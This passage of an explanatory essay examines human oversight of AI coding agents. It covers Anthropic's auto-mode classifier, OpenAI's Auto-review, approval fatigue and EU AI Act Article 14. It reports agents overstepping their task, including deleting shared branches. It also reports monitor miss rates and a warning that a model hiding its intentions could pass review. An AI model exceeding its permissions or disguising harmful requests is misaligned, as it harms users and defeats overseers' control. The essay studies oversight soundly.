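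Such rules are common. In June 2026, according to Anthropic's August article, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an exemption for shell commands. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% exempted programs such as Python that can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority allowed all commands beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed a command that started another copy of Codex without the usual restrictions.

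A strict default can therefore protect less than it appears to. If users switch off the checks in a quarter of sessions and catch 13.6% of dangerous commands in the rest, they catch only about 10% overall, assuming dangerous commands are equally common in both kinds of session. Broad exemptions would lower that share further.

### Automated screening

Anthropic's alternative, called auto mode, uses a classifier, a model that sorts actions into those to allow and those to block. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic describes how it works:

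1. Claude Code carries out actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, without consulting the classifier. It also follows the user's narrow exemptions but suspends very broad ones.
2. Edits inside the project go ahead too, because the user can review and reverse them later.
3. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests. Its quick first pass errs on the side of blocking.
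4. If the first pass flags an action, a slower second pass makes the final decision.
5. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and tries to find a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code turns to the user.

In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent found matching branches on a shared server and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode's classifier should block this command because the deletion is hard to reverse and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken explanation cannot influence it.

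The second pass trades safety for fewer interruptions. In Anthropic's tests, the first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and both passes together blocked only 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user.

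When it described this design, Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode might be a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. The August experiment suggests that such people are rare. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
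| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode stopped 937 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of the 116 it allowed. Having testers review every command in addition to auto mode would therefore have raised the total only to 943, so people who click through every request seem to be a poor backup for the classifier. People who only had to look at a few difficult cases might do better, but the experiment did not test this. Anthropic also did not report how many harmless commands auto mode or the testers refused.

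Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence because users chose between manual approval and auto mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

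In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's article, Simon Willison (2026), a programmer outside Anthropic, agrees that screening is better than constant approval. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

OpenAI's version, Auto-review, gives the decision to a second agent. Codex works freely inside the sandbox, and the reviewing agent considers any request to go beyond it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

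| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewing agent | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer alternative | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

With Auto-review, the user had to answer three requests instead of the 720 that manual approval would have required. In tests with invented cases, the reviewing agent denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent went too far in trying to complete its task. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security and that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless.

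The user's three cases provide no information about mistakes among the 713 approved actions or the 9,280 that nobody reviewed. Only a random audit could show how common such mistakes are.

### Interruptions by users and questions from agents

Users who don't approve each action can still watch the agent and interrupt it. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts until Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

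Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving individual actions to monitoring and intervening when necessary. This is plausible, but people who use the product 750 times may have differed from other users from the start. They may also attempt harder tasks that need more corrections. An interruption does not always mean that someone caught a mistake. In a sample of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%.

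Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

An agent can make up for some of this by asking questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

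An agent's questions help with ambiguous instructions, but they are less reliable for catching errors. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. An agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask, and the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues found in coding agents suggests that such mistakes could be common. To judge how useful the questions are, researchers would also need to know how often the agent made a mistake without asking.

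*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites a study by Shao and colleagues in which collaboration between agents and users improved performance, whether the users were real or simulated. With simulated users, communication problems also increased the number of steps needed to complete a task. Real users can cause much longer delays, since an agent that asks a question at 10 pm may wait until morning for the answer.

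### Checkpoints and finished work

Many organisations limit how many steps an agent can take before a person intervenes. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in regular use or pilot trials. Of these systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before human intervention, and 47% for fewer than five. In interviews about 20 deployed systems, teams described people as the final check on an agent's output, even when the agent served customers.

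Limiting how many steps an agent takes reduces the number of errors that can accumulate. In the earlier example of ten steps with independent errors, stopping after five would raise the chance of error-free work from 60% to 77%. But the limit does not measure how carefully anyone checks the work when the agent stops.

The survey is also a limited guide to current practice. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through professional networks and agent-related events, made every question optional, and collected the answers between July and October 2025. They advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Since then, the longest turns taken by one coding agent, Claude Code, have become longer: the top 0.1% lasted at least 25 minutes in October 2025 and at least 45 minutes in January 2026. The typical turn still lasted only about 45 seconds.

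An agent's finished work is harder to review when nothing looks wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced either correct code, code that visibly failed a set of checks, or code with a defect that the checks did not detect. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it.

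These participants took passed checks as a sign that they didn't need to step in, much as a self-checkout attendant reads an unlit lamp. Dissanayake and colleagues heard similar accounts in earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users. One person said they paid little attention to what an agent was doing unless it wasn't working. Another became more careful after an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

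Users who take part while an agent is working may find errors that are hard to spot at the end. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested PISTA, an agent that divides its work into steps the user can inspect and change. Sixteen people used both PISTA and an ordinary agent. With PISTA, they found errors that a review of the finished spreadsheet would have missed. Taking part actively also affected how well they understood the task.

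This seems to conflict with the evidence against approving every action, perhaps because the two kinds of approval require different judgments. A PISTA user might consider whether a formula should include last year's sales, which they are well placed to judge. Someone answering a permission request has to decide whether a technical command may run, often without being told how it fits into the task. People may also have paid more attention in the PISTA experiment because it was short and the tool was new to them.

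### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that current agents don't merely overload their overseers but make them less capable. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Tests before release cannot cover everything a flexible agent might do, and reviewing its outputs does not reliably reveal its errors. People therefore have to supervise it while it works.
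2. Doing this well requires attention, an understanding of the current situation and skill in the task itself.
3. Using agents weakens all three. Users get tired of approving requests, lose track of what the agent has done and have less practice at doing the work themselves.
4. As agents become more capable, people are therefore less prepared for the rare cases where they most need to intervene.

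This extends Bainbridge's ironies to AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop. Developers often train or evaluate systems using people's approval, so if tired users approve a plan because it reads smoothly, the system may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. Users would then check even less carefully, and the next round of training would reinforce that style of summary.

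The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment shows that people can get worse at reviewing requests within a single session, but it does not show a lasting loss of skill. As evidence of lasting loss, Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on research into other kinds of automation and AI use, including a study that measured brain connectivity while people wrote essays with a language model. They present the feedback loop as a risk and do not claim to have observed it in a deployed agent.

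They propose remedies for both developers and the organisations that use agents:

- **Make people think before they approve.** A user could write down their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?"
- **Reserve attention for decisions that need it.** Developers could set clear limits on what the agent may do alone, automate routine checks and group related changes so that a person can judge them together.
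- **Measure the quality of oversight.** An organisation could plant known errors, or watch for people who approve more complex work without spending longer on it.
- **Preserve skill and alertness.** People could regularly do the task without AI, take breaks and rotate between jobs.
- **Change the overseer's role.** Someone who benefits from approving the work should not be the person who checks it, and targets for output should not punish careful review.

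Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring oversight is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start working to improve their scores instead of their oversight. They also cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. They argue for these remedies but do not test them on people supervising agents, so it is unclear which would help most.

Mitchell and colleagues also respond to three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to follow as they happen. Experienced users interrupt agents more often, which suggests some adaptation, but nobody knows whether they catch a larger share of mistakes.

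Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help but argue that tired people may not read them and that a better interface does not shorten an exhausting shift. The last objection is that better-aligned systems will need less oversight. They answer that this relies on progress developers have not yet demonstrated, and that training on human approval could reward the agreeable behaviour that weakens scrutiny.

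### Fewer interruptions, better chosen

Mitchell and colleagues disagree with Anthropic about how well current products support oversight, but both regard human attention as limited. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily improving safety. It would prefer rules that focus on whether people can effectively monitor agents and intervene. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that work with fewer interruptions, but its argument does not depend on that interest.

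Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, five of which are dangerous. A user who has to approve all of them and catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones will stop an average of 0.68 dangerous actions. Now suppose a screen sends the user only 20 actions, including four of the dangerous ones. The user will stop more than before if they recognise at least 18% of those four. At 30 seconds each, reviewing 20 actions takes ten minutes, while reviewing all 1,000 takes more than eight hours.

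The advantage depends on the screen as well as the user. If the user recognises half of the dangerous actions that reach them, the screen has to pass on at least 28% of all dangerous actions to do better than asking the user to approve every action. None of these experiments measured how well people judge a small set of actions that a screen has selected from an agent's real work, so the user's recognition rate in this calculation is a guess.

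Some users already choose which actions to review based on the possible consequences. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that use auto mode. An engineer at the software company Gusto goes back to checking each action by hand when Claude works on the systems that run the company's live services. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reads Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

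These are accounts from satisfied customers on Anthropic's own website, and they don't show how many mistakes the checks prevented. But the choices fit the escalation rule, p × r × L > k. A message to a colleague may be unlikely to contain a serious mistake, but it is hard to take back, and a person can read it and catch such a mistake with little effort.

Fewer interruptions also mean that people go longer without being involved in the agent's work. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as under the previous default. Before judging a request, the user may need a short account of what the agent has done and why the action matters.

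### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. These would include an agent that ranks applicants, but not usually a coding agent used for ordinary programming.

The article requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to:

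- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to suit each system's risks, autonomy and context of use. It does not generally require a person to approve every action. But for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

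These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start applying to most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them shortly beforehand. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date is for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including recruitment, and the second is for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law.

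Agents make some of these requirements hard to meet. A person cannot take back an email once the agent has sent it, so the system would need to pause beforehand. A stop button is of little use if the harmful step takes a fraction of a second. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules describe what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can at each decision. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so.

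An approval button on every action could create this illusion. Developers could test for it by planting dangerous actions, as Anthropic did, and counting how many the overseers stop.
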